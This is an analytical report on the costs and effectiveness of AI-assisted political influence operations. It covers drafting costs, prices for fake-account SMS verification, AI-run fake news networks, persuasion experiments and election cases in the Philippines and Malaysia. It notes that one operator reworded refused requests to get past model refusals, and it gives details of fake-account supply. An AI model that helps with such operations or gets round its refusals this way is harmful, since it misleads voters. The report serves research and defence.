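*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of a social media post that a person writes with that of one that AI drafts and a person checks. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the arithmetic is still useful.

A writer who earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour costs the operator w/L per post. If AI writes the drafts, the same person only has to approve, lightly edit or reject them. Suppose that checking is a times as fast as writing. Each draft then costs w/(aL) in wages, plus a fee c for using the AI model. Only a share p of the drafts is good enough to post, so the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one usable post. The cost per usable post is therefore:

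(c + w/(aL)) / p

If a writer earns $10 an hour and writes five posts an hour, each post costs $2. If the same person checks AI drafts instead, and checks five times as fast as they write, they get through 25 drafts an hour at 40 cents each. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable and the model's fee is close to zero, a usable post costs 40 cents divided by 0.75, or about 53 cents, which is 73 percent less than the $2 post.

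When the fee is negligible, w and L drop out of the comparison, and the AI-assisted post costs 1/(ap) times as much as the human one. An operator in Kuala Lumpur would therefore save the same percentage as one in St Petersburg if the AI worked equally well for both, though the amount of money saved could be very different. Someone who earns $2 an hour and writes 20 short comments in that time costs 10 cents per comment, of which AI would save about 7. AI saves money only when ap is greater than one, so if checking is five times as fast as writing, more than a fifth of the drafts must be usable.

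Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average, using wages and quotas from press reports about Russian troll operations, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour for roughly 5 to 25 posts. Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists check posts than write them, so Musser tried speeds from 2 to 10 times faster, based partly on studies of programmers who used AI assistants. On average, AI became worthwhile when about 25 percent of its drafts were usable. When 75 percent were usable, it cut the cost of a post by over 67 percent and saved more than $3 million across a campaign of 10 million posts.

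AI saves less money for operators who never paid for much original writing. Musser notes that some Egyptian and Saudi campaigns automatically posted verses from the Quran, and AI would make such posts more varied but not much cheaper. The variety would still help operators, because identical posts are one of the main clues investigators use to find a network.

The usable share also depends on the task. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a human or an AI had written election disinformation set in Britain. Across 13 models, participants thought a human had written 53 percent of the AI-written items about members of Parliament when the items had a left-wing perspective, and 48 percent when they had a right-wing one. The figure was 44 percent for false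 voting information about particular localities. The models dated from 2019 to early 2024, and current ones probably do better, but an operator who wants convincing local detail about a seat in Sabah may still have to discard more drafts than one who wants general complaints about the government.

Refusals also lower the usable share. Two of the 13 models, Llama 2 and Gemma, refused often enough to be of limited use for a large operation. The operator of the Malaysian platform found ways to reword refused requests, but this took time, which the worked example leaves out.

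Operators also have set-up costs. Musser estimated that an operation that publishes AI posts without checking them recovers each dollar of set-up cost after about 2.33 posts. An operator who spends $10,000 on building a system would recover it after about 23,000 posts, or 23 from each account in a network of a thousand. A firm with several clients could easily publish that many, but a candidate for one state seat might never need to.

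### What falling AI prices change

AI has become far cheaper since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

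This barely changes the worked example. Musser assumed that a post contained about 40 tokens, the words and parts of words that AI companies charge for, which cost about a quarter of a cent with OpenAI's most powerful model of 2023. If that fee fell 13-fold a year for three years, it would be almost zero, but a usable post would cost only a third of a cent less, because nearly all of its cost is the checker's wages.

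The table uses the same $10 wage and five posts an hour to compare different ways of working.

| Way of working | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes everything | $2.00 |
| AI drafts at 2023 prices; a person checks five times as fast as they write; 75 percent of drafts are usable | $0.54 |
| The same, with a free AI model | $0.53 |
| AI drafts; a person checks 20 times as fast as they write; 95 percent of drafts are usable | $0.11 |
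| AI drafts at 2023 prices; nobody checks; 75 percent of drafts are usable | Under $0.01, with one bad post for every three good ones |

An operator willing to publish unchecked posts could already do so for less than a cent each in 2023. Cheaper AI mainly helps operators who care about quality, because they can now afford a much better model, whose drafts should need less checking.

The 13-fold figure may also be too high for some of the work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which tests whether a model can write a believable political comment in Malay. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to build an index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. By that measure, prices fell by roughly 52 percent a year (0.73 log points), but the price of a completed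 task stopped falling. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem before answering, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

Rewriting a news story takes little reasoning, so an operator can use a small model and see nearly the decline that Roodman and Bye found. Zhu's result is probably a better guide to larger jobs, such as programming the Malaysian platform's dashboards.

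### The price of a fake account

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, so an operator who wants a thousand accounts needs many phone numbers. Companies with thousands of SIM cards rent out the numbers. The buyer registers with the vendor's number, and the vendor passes on the code. A SIM card can be used to register on hundreds of platforms, but usually only once on each, so the supply is limited and the price varies with demand.

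Researchers at the University of Cambridge, led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, track these prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. They introduced it in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers collect prices and stock levels from some of the busiest vendors and give more weight to prices at which more verifications are for sale.

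Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) reported that a verification with a Malaysian number cost 40 cents on average on 23 December 2025, and that vendors had more than 1.7 million of them in stock. The table compares Malaysiakini's prices for individual platforms with the global averages in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The global figures come from an earlier period, so small differences mean little.

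| Platform | Malaysian number, 23 December 2025 | Global average, year to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| TikTok | $0.13 | $0.11 |
| Facebook | $0.18 | $0.08 (listed as Meta) |
| Telegram | $0.66 | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.42 | $1.02 |

At these prices, verifying a thousand X accounts with Malaysian numbers would cost $50. The real cost would be higher because some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Even at the lower rate, with no refunds for failed attempts, a thousand successful verifications on X would cost about $240.

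AI has almost no influence on the price of verifying a fake account, which depends much more on the cost of SIM cards and the rules for buying them. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must prove residency, the average verification cost $4.93 during the study, compared with $0.10 in the United Kingdom. But rules alone do not guarantee a high price. Verifications remain cheap in Malaysia, which requires identification and has limited each person to five prepaid cards since June 2017.

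Prices for some platforms rise before elections. The Cambridge researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They argue that operators need local numbers on WhatsApp and Telegram because users can see where a phone number comes from, while a Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another without most readers noticing.

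A 15 percent rise would add about 21 cents to the price of a Malaysian WhatsApp account, which would hardly deter anyone. The rise is more useful as a sign of demand, though the researchers cannot identify the buyers and infer their purpose from the timing. COTSI publishes prices daily, so anyone looking for early preparations for GE16 could watch the price of Malaysian WhatsApp accounts.

Fake engagement was also cheap before operators had much help from AI. COTSI cites a test from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, the million artificial views requested for Prime Minister Anwar's account would have cost about €111. Comments cost much more than views, at 5 cents each, presumably in part because they need text. AI could make the text cheaper, but 5 cents was already close to the cost of the cheapest human-written post in Musser's model.

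Generative AI may improve the quality of fake accounts more than it lowers their price. It can give each account a different face, biography and writing style, and enable the account to reply to other users. The University of Cambridge cites a network of 1,140 X accounts, about the size of the Malaysian network, that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

### Producing a fake news site

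The LKM network illustrates how little labour a large group of fake news sites now requires. Anthropic found that the operator registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran roughly 70 sites from shared hosting, each with a matching X account. Claude returned every article in a fixed format, with HTML code, a set length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so the operator's software could publish it automatically. The links were meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

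The network published at least 8,913 articles, an average of 127 per site. Williams and colleagues give prices that allow a rough estimate of what these would cost. They cite a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, and calculate that Google's Gemini could write 300 articles for 30 cents in total. At those prices, 8,913 articles would cost about $134,000 from the content service and $9 from Gemini. Running the open-weight model Llama 3 on a rented computer would cost about $270.

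These figures exaggerate the saving. LKM used Claude rather than Gemini, somebody had to design and supervise the system, and an operator without AI would probably have copied articles instead of paying $15 for each. But a copied article cannot easily serve several clients. LKM's software rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and added a political angle to stories that had none. Doing that by hand in 20 languages would have required a staff of translators and editors.

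Anthropic removed the account early and found little observable engagement from real people with most of the articles. It rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale, the same as the Malaysian platform.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what changes when an existing site adopts AI. It examines DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

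Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. If its spending had stayed the same, the cost per article would have fallen by 58 percent. But the researchers had no information about the site's costs and could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

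DC Weekly's copied articles must have cost very little too, so the greater benefit of AI may have been a wider choice of source articles. Before September, the site had to find articles that already had the political slant it wanted. Afterwards it could take a mainstream article and have the model add the slant, and its topics became more varied. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles about Ukraine were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

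The operators apparently did not read everything before publishing it. A few articles included the model's notes about its instructions, such as a note that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO. These mistakes allowed researchers to date the switch to AI and learn what the operators had asked for. Operators run this risk when they save money on human checkers, whose wages make up most of the cost in Musser's model.

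Some sites may pay for themselves through advertising. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) describes an investigation by the news agency AFP into a group of Facebook pages run from Vietnam. The pages, such as "Swimming Secrets", began in mid-2025 as fan pages for athletes. Several later switched to Australian politics and linked to websites full of advertisements and probably AI-generated articles. One widespread story falsely claimed that Pauline Hanson, leader of the far-right One Nation party, had sued the governing Labor Party for US$12 million.

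Cheaper articles mean a higher profit on each click for a business like this, and no political client has to pay. The people behind the pages may not care about Australian politics. If so, the pages would be clickbait rather than an influence operation, though readers would see the same false stories. AI is also not the only reason the business exists. AFP notes that low labour and electricity costs had long supported click farming in Vietnam.

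The pages also seem easy to replace. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 13 of them in March 2026 after AFP contacted it. A similar page, "AU News Today", had already started publishing in February.

### Management

An operation with hundreds of accounts and dozens of sites needs somebody to assign work, keep the messages consistent and check the results. Anthropic found that operators increasingly put their instructions into files that Claude reads at the start of each session. Some of these files contained approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection, and operators reused parts of them almost unchanged across hundreds of sessions. People producing content from a central system like this did not need to coordinate with one another or know who the others were.

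AI can also help supervise human employees. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to draft contracts and job descriptions for a pro-Russian radio operation. The operator then had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to keep or fire.

Anthropic did not estimate how many working hours AI saved. The saving could matter more to a small firm than to a political party, since a party already has officials who can organise volunteers and contractors. A company selling influence-as-a-service might be viable only if one or two people can run its system for several customers at once.

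### The costs that remain

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large number of accounts often costs more, which limits the overall saving. The 73 percent reduction in writing costs in the worked example would cut an operator's total budget by 58 percent if writing made up 80 percent of it, but by only 15 percent if writing made up 20 percent.

Fake accounts are hard to maintain because platforms suspend them. If X removed every account in a network of 1,000 once a week, the operator would need about 4,300 replacements a month. Verifying them at Malaysian prices would cost only about $220, but each new account would start without followers or a history, so ordinary users would have little reason to notice it.

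The Malaysian platform's software regularly changed the internet addresses of its disguised accounts and renewed their cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a returning browser. An operator with such software still has to buy internet addresses and wait for the accounts to age. Phone numbers from physical SIM cards also cost more than virtual numbers, but platforms are less likely to reject them.

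Saving money can make a network easier to find. Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent sites to one operator through LKM's shared hosting, and most of the commenting accounts were created in the same two months. To avoid these patterns, an operator would have to use different hosts and open accounts gradually, which takes more money and time.

Platforms do not catch everything. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, buys fake engagement each year to test whether platforms detect and remove it. In its sixth annual test, it found that services selling fake engagement were still widely available. However, the test used non-political posts, and buying a few thousand likes is easier than keeping a convincing political persona active through an election campaign.

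Real audiences are harder to get than fake accounts and sites. The Vietnam-run pages gathered tens of thousands of followers by posting about sport before they turned to politics. In Anthropic's cases, most content attracted little or no authentic engagement, and the operations that reached the most real people did so through state media that already had audiences, including radio and television.

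Campaigns in Southeast Asia can pay influencers instead of running fake accounts or fake news sites. *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025) modelled the cost of commissioning influencers on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok during the 2022 Philippine elections and found high demand for them. AI can write an influencer's script for less than a cent, but the influencer can still charge for access to their followers.

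## Does personalised political content change votes?

AI can change people's political opinions in experiments, but personalising the message adds little to the effect. The experiments measured opinions, voting intentions and petition signatures, not votes in real elections.

### How personalisation works

To personalise its messages, a campaign has to collect data on voters, sort them into groups, write a version for each group and deliver each version to the right people.

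The data might come from the electoral roll, membership lists, surveys or canvassers' notes. AI can fill some gaps by guessing people's politics, for example, from what they write online, which *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) examines. But a guess about an anonymous account is of little use in a constituency campaign unless the operator also knows where the account's owner votes.

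Sorting voters is easy once the data are in one place. Campaigns did it with ordinary databases long before language models, and in Malaysia a name alone often suggests whether a voter is Malay, Chinese or Indian. AI mainly helps to merge records that don't match and to interpret text such as written survey answers.

AI saves the most time on writing. A team that once had time for three leaflets can now produce a separate message for every age group, language and district, or even for every voter.

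To deliver personalised content, a campaign still needs phone numbers, an approved advertising account, a place in the right WhatsApp groups or people willing to knock on doors. A language model supplies none of these. Anthropic reported no means of delivery for the Malaysian platform's constituency profiles.

Campaigns can use the same data to decide whom to contact or what to tell each person. Most of the experiments on AI tested only whether changing the message helps. Choosing whom to contact may be worth more, since it saves a campaign from spending money on safe seats and committed opponents, and it doesn't require generative AI.

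### What Malaysian parties do openly

Before the Johor and Negeri Sembilan state elections, several Malaysian parties spoke openly about using such tools in The Straits Times' *From ceramah to chatbots* (2026). (Ceramah are political talks, common in Malaysian campaigns.) Chong Sin Woon, secretary-general of the MCA, said the party uploaded electoral rolls, membership databases, historical records and internal surveys to an AI platform, which combined and analysed them. Anwar's party, PKR, has introduced a digital campaign system called Teras for all future elections.

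Others described smaller or less definite plans. UMNO's youth wing expected AI to help with posters, songs, memes and checking rivals' claims. The DAP, a partner of PKR, was exploring AI for analysis and for communicating in several languages. Tun Faisal Ismail Aziz of the opposition party Bersatu mentioned "more precise message delivery to specific voter segments", and added that parties must use AI ethically and must not use it to spread false information. These are party officials' statements about their own tools, so they are better evidence of what the parties want than of how well the tools work.

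Chong described something close to the database behind the Malaysian platform, which also combined electoral data with other records. Having such a database therefore doesn't show that somebody is running an influence operation, because that depends on whether the sender hides who they are.

A party can also misuse personalisation under its own name, for example by using leaked phone numbers or making contradictory promises to different groups. The contradictions are harder to catch when each group sees only its own message, and rivals and journalists can't answer claims they never see.

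### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested personalised political messages written by GPT-4, the most powerful public model at the time. American participants gave details such as their age, education and politics, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a 200-word message on the spot. Some received a message tailored to their own details, some received one tailored to the wrong details, and others received the best general message GPT-4 could write.

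Across four issues, the general message shifted opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that tailoring backfires. But on two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the general message was clearly more persuasive. Giving GPT-4 nine personal details instead of one made no detectable difference.

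Perhaps the best arguments on these issues appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have relied on crude stereotypes of what, say, a religious older man believes. Better models might fix the second problem but not the first. Hackenburg and Margetts expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed that their result did not prove that AI can't personalise effectively.

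*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political adverts tailored to people's personalities worked better than untailored ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage persisted even with a pop-up warning. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly better than a generic one. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than age or education, but data on it is harder to obtain. Electoral rolls, for example, don't record it.

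*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model for nine minutes on average and then rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

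The researchers tested three ways of personalising the chatbot's messages. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two used personal data, including age, ideology and party, either to train the model or to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. The average version of the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for only about a twentieth of the effect.

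The 0.43-point figure may understate the value of tailoring as a whole. A chatbot without a personal file can still respond to what the participant types, so even the "non-personalised" conversations were partly tailored. The figure measures what an operator gains from having data before the conversation starts, as the Malaysian platform did.

An experiment by Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading people than human debaters did. If the chance of persuading somebody were 50 percent, that would raise it to 64 percent. The increase includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people for reasons unrelated to personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites it as the effect of personalisation, compared with a persuader without personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the experiment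 correctly, and notes that other large studies found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts.

### How strong and lasting is AI persuasion?

Conversation adds more to persuasion than personal data does. In the *Science* study, chatting with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the model, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent. The written messages still shifted opinion by about seven points, so an operator who can only post text can persuade people, though less effectively.

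The AI was most persuasive when the researchers told it to supply facts and evidence. This instruction made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

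An operator wouldn't need the most advanced model either. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to select the most promising replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, similar to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how chatbots affect support for candidates rather than policies, in a study that *Nature* published at the same time. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that brief chats moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Americans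 had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, which would make them harder to persuade.

Newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots persuaded Americans about as well as campaign videos did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested newer models with 19,145 participants, found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign videos. In its first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by 20 points, compared with 14 for a video. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because participants talked with them for seven turns but watched the video for a minute at most.

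AI can also persuade people better than skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers restricted it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Fake accounts that reply to strangers on X face a similar limit, since few people would read 300-word answers there.

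Most of the effect fades. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter a great deal to somebody trying to influence GE16 a year ahead, but less in the last days of a two-week campaign.

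Changing somebody's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator might therefore find it easier to mobilise a party's supporters than to convert its opponents, although signing an online petition takes much less effort than going to vote.

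### Why a survey participant differs from a voter

To be persuaded, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to give the message their attention. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through TikTok is not paid to stay and may give a political post two seconds. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the candidate study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

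Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advert, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A fake account could reply to people who never asked for a conversation, but it would still need them to answer. Pretending to be human might help start the exchange, but in the same study the chatbot was equally persuasive when it said it was an AI.

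The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison depends heavily on how much they discounted the adverts' effect. They asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, and did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the median answer, adverts would cost about $7 a vote, far less than the chatbots.

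A search found no similar experiments on Southeast Asian voters or in the region's languages. The results from Britain and North America may not transfer well. Malaysians who vote along racial or religious lines may be harder to persuade, but the country also has millions of new voters, some of whom may have no firm party preference. Models may also write less persuasively in Malay or Tamil than in English. The difference between the American and Polish results is a good reason not to assume that any single figure applies to Malaysia.

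### What it would take to change a seat

The 2022 race in Paya Besar, a constituency in the state of Pahang, was close. Barisan Nasional won with 26,899 of the 61,983 valid votes. Perikatan Nasional, then an alliance led by PAS and Bersatu, received 25,582, which left a margin of 1,317. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the margin by two, so 659 switches would have changed the result.

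That is 1.06 percent of the 61,983 people who cast a valid vote. Suppose a message makes one in a hundred of the people it reaches switch from Barisan Nasional to Perikatan Nasional, after subtracting anyone it pushes the other way. Even if it reached every voter, it would produce only 620 switches, 39 too few. A smaller audience would require a larger effect on each person.

| Share of Paya Besar's voters reached | Number reached | Share of them who must switch |
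|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 61,983 | 1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 30,992 | 2.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 6,198 | 10.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 620 | Impossible, because 659 must switch |

One in a hundred is not an especially pessimistic assumption. In the *Science* study, a written AI message shifted opinion by about seven points. Applying the experts' median of 14 percent for adverts reduces that to about one point. Even this is generous to the operator, because it counts a small rise in agreement with a policy as a changed vote.

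Chatbots have a stronger effect but a smaller audience. If all of Paya Besar's voters saw an advert like the one on Meta and responded at the same rate, about 550 would have a conversation. Even if all 550 switched, the result would stand, and at the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, only about 27 would switch. The main obstacle would be the small number of voters willing to talk to a political chatbot rather than money, since 659 votes at $48 to $74 each would cost less than $50,000.

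Good data would help the operator choose whom to contact. An operator who could identify Barisan Nasional's 26,899 voters could try to switch them and ignore the other 35,084. But the ballot is secret, so the operator would have to guess from age, ethnicity and past results. Perikatan Nasional could also have won without converting anybody, by raising turnout. Roughly 17,800 registered voters in Paya Besar cast no valid vote, and the votes of 1,318 of them, about 7 percent, would have been enough.

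Some seats could be flipped with far less. In Gua Musang, in Kelantan, Perikatan Nasional beat Barisan Nasional by 163 votes out of 48,377, so 82 voters switching from Perikatan to Barisan would have reversed the result. A message that switched one in every hundred people it reached would have had to reach about 8,200 people, or 17 percent of those who voted. But it is hard to know beforehand which seats will be that close. An operator would have to risk wasting effort on a seat that was never in doubt or reach a much larger audience by covering every plausible seat.

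## What had already happened in the region's elections?

In the Southeast Asian cases since 2023, operators have used AI mainly to write short comments and to generate faces, voices and videos. Investigators can often show that a group of accounts worked together, but they rarely learn who paid for the operation.

### Philippines

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 with the help of a social media campaign. The Oxford Internet Institute estimated that the campaign cost $200,000. By the 2022 election, researchers valued the country's entire political influence industry at 1.5 billion pesos, or about $27 million, according to *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, by the journalist Regine Cabato for the Influence Industry Project.

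Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the Philippine presidency in 2022 with Rodrigo Duterte's daughter Sara as his vice president, but the two families later fell out. In March 2025 the Marcos government arrested Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the International Criminal Court, which had accused him of murder as a crime against humanity during his war on drugs. The midterm elections followed two months later.

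Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined 1,890 X profiles that had discussed Duterte's arrest and flagged about a third as fake. Most of the flagged accounts praised him or attacked the court. The Star's *Duterte praise, Philippine election spin driven by fake accounts* reported that they posted identical text and hashtags in simultaneous bursts. Cyabra thought the accounts probably had a single source but did not trace it.

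The suspected fake accounts wrote more than 1,300 of some 5,500 posts and comments, or about 24 percent, so they posted less on average than the other accounts. Their posts drew about 7,000 likes, comments and shares, or roughly five each. Cyabra's figure of 11.8 million views was an estimate of potential reach.

Cyabra's estimate of one-third came without an error rate. The company says that fake accounts usually make up 7 to 10 percent of online conversations about divisive subjects. If the true figure in this case was 10 percent, and the software caught every fake account but also wrongly flagged a quarter of the real ones, it would have flagged 32.5 percent of the profiles, close to what Cyabra reported. A quarter would be a high error rate, but Duterte has many devoted supporters who copy one another's slogans and post at the same moments, and software that looks for coordination could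 easily flag them wrongly. Cyabra also has a commercial reason to find a large problem.

Cyabra judged 37 percent of 2,154 profiles that discussed the election between 1 January and 10 March to be fake, and about 45 percent of 3,033 profiles that discussed a coalition backed by the government. The second figure is a share of profiles discussing one coalition, although The Star reported it as "up to 45%" of discussions about the elections. The fake profiles in the election study took positions across the political spectrum, so Duterte's side was probably not the only one using them.

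In this case, Cyabra used AI for detection. The reported findings include no evidence that the operators used AI, and posting identical text doesn't require a language model.

There is much better evidence that a campaign for the other side used AI. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (June 2025) described how users connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, had used ChatGPT to promote President Marcos. They had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. ChatGPT then wrote batches of comments on each theme in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments were usually no longer than ten words, and most praised Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte, whom some of them called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in the *Shrek* films.

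Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels the operation had created. The channels began posting in mid-February 2025 and all carried the same videos with different captions. On Facebook, the operation commented on reports by mainstream news outlets. Its stated aim was to flood the comment sections.

OpenAI found at least thousands of comments. Those it identified online each received fewer than ten replies, likes or shares, and most received none. OpenAI rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

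AI can't have saved the operation much money on writing. If the operation posted 5,000 comments, the low-paid writer in the earlier example would have charged $500 for them, at 10 cents each. AI would have saved about $350 of that. AI may have been more useful for sales, since the users also had ChatGPT write pitches and statistical analyses of the operation's performance.

The link to Comm&Sense is fairly strong. OpenAI could see what the users asked for, and some of their requests were for ordinary commercial marketing, as one would expect from a public relations firm with several clients. OpenAI presumed the political work had a client but did not identify one. As with the Malaysian platform, favourable comments about a leader do not show that the leader ordered them. The users tried several times to return after OpenAI banned them, and the company's website and social media pages later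 went offline.

Cabato's account of the 2025 campaign suggests that influence operations do not always become more sophisticated. In 2019 a troll farm employee told her that platforms were catching more fake accounts, so staff had to give each account a life outside politics and write more individual messages. In 2022 operators turned to small influencers who appeared on camera. By 2025 many operators were again posting the same text from multiple accounts. Some of these posts credited Duterte with a popular free-tuition law whose original author was Bam Aquino, a liberal senator.

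Cabato links this to weaker enforcement. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track posts, and had announced it would stop supporting fact-checking, while US funding cuts affected the researchers who monitored these campaigns. AI's ability to word every post differently is less useful if the platform isn't looking for duplicates. Some enforcement continued. TikTok said it removed a million accounts and three inauthentic networks in the two months before the vote, but it didn't reveal whom they supported.

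Cabato's conclusion is a reporter's judgement rather than a count of campaigns. She also found that AI was speeding up the production of deepfakes and customised text. The fact-checking organisation Vera Files traced false reports of mass resignations from the army and police to a few accounts whose formulaic scripts suggested AI use. The scripts are weak evidence of this, because people write formulaic scripts too. Other false posts simply relabelled photographs of foreign protests as rallies for Duterte.

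Much of the money went to people and pages with an audience. Rappler, a Philippine news site, calculated that YouTube influencers could earn up to 20,000 pesos (about $350) a day from pro-Duterte content. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism found that advertisers posing as media outlets had spent more than 48 million pesos on political ads.

Some of the campaigning against Marcos came from China. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described a small network of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts in English accusing Marcos of using drugs and manipulating elections. The network also attacked Vietnam over the environment in the South China Sea and wrote comments in Cantonese against Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists. Many of the posts about Marcos included a video that supposedly showed him taking drugs. The Philippine government had already said the video was a deepfake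 or digitally altered, and OpenAI's models had not made it.

OpenAI traced the operation to China but did not name an organisation. The operation's posts resembled those of Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese operation described earlier, but OpenAI found no technical link. Without relying on OpenAI, the Philippine news site Philstar.com also found part of the network on X, where it kept running after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. Many other cases lack this kind of independent investigation. OpenAI rated the operation Category Two and found that the only replies to its posts often came from the operators' own accounts.

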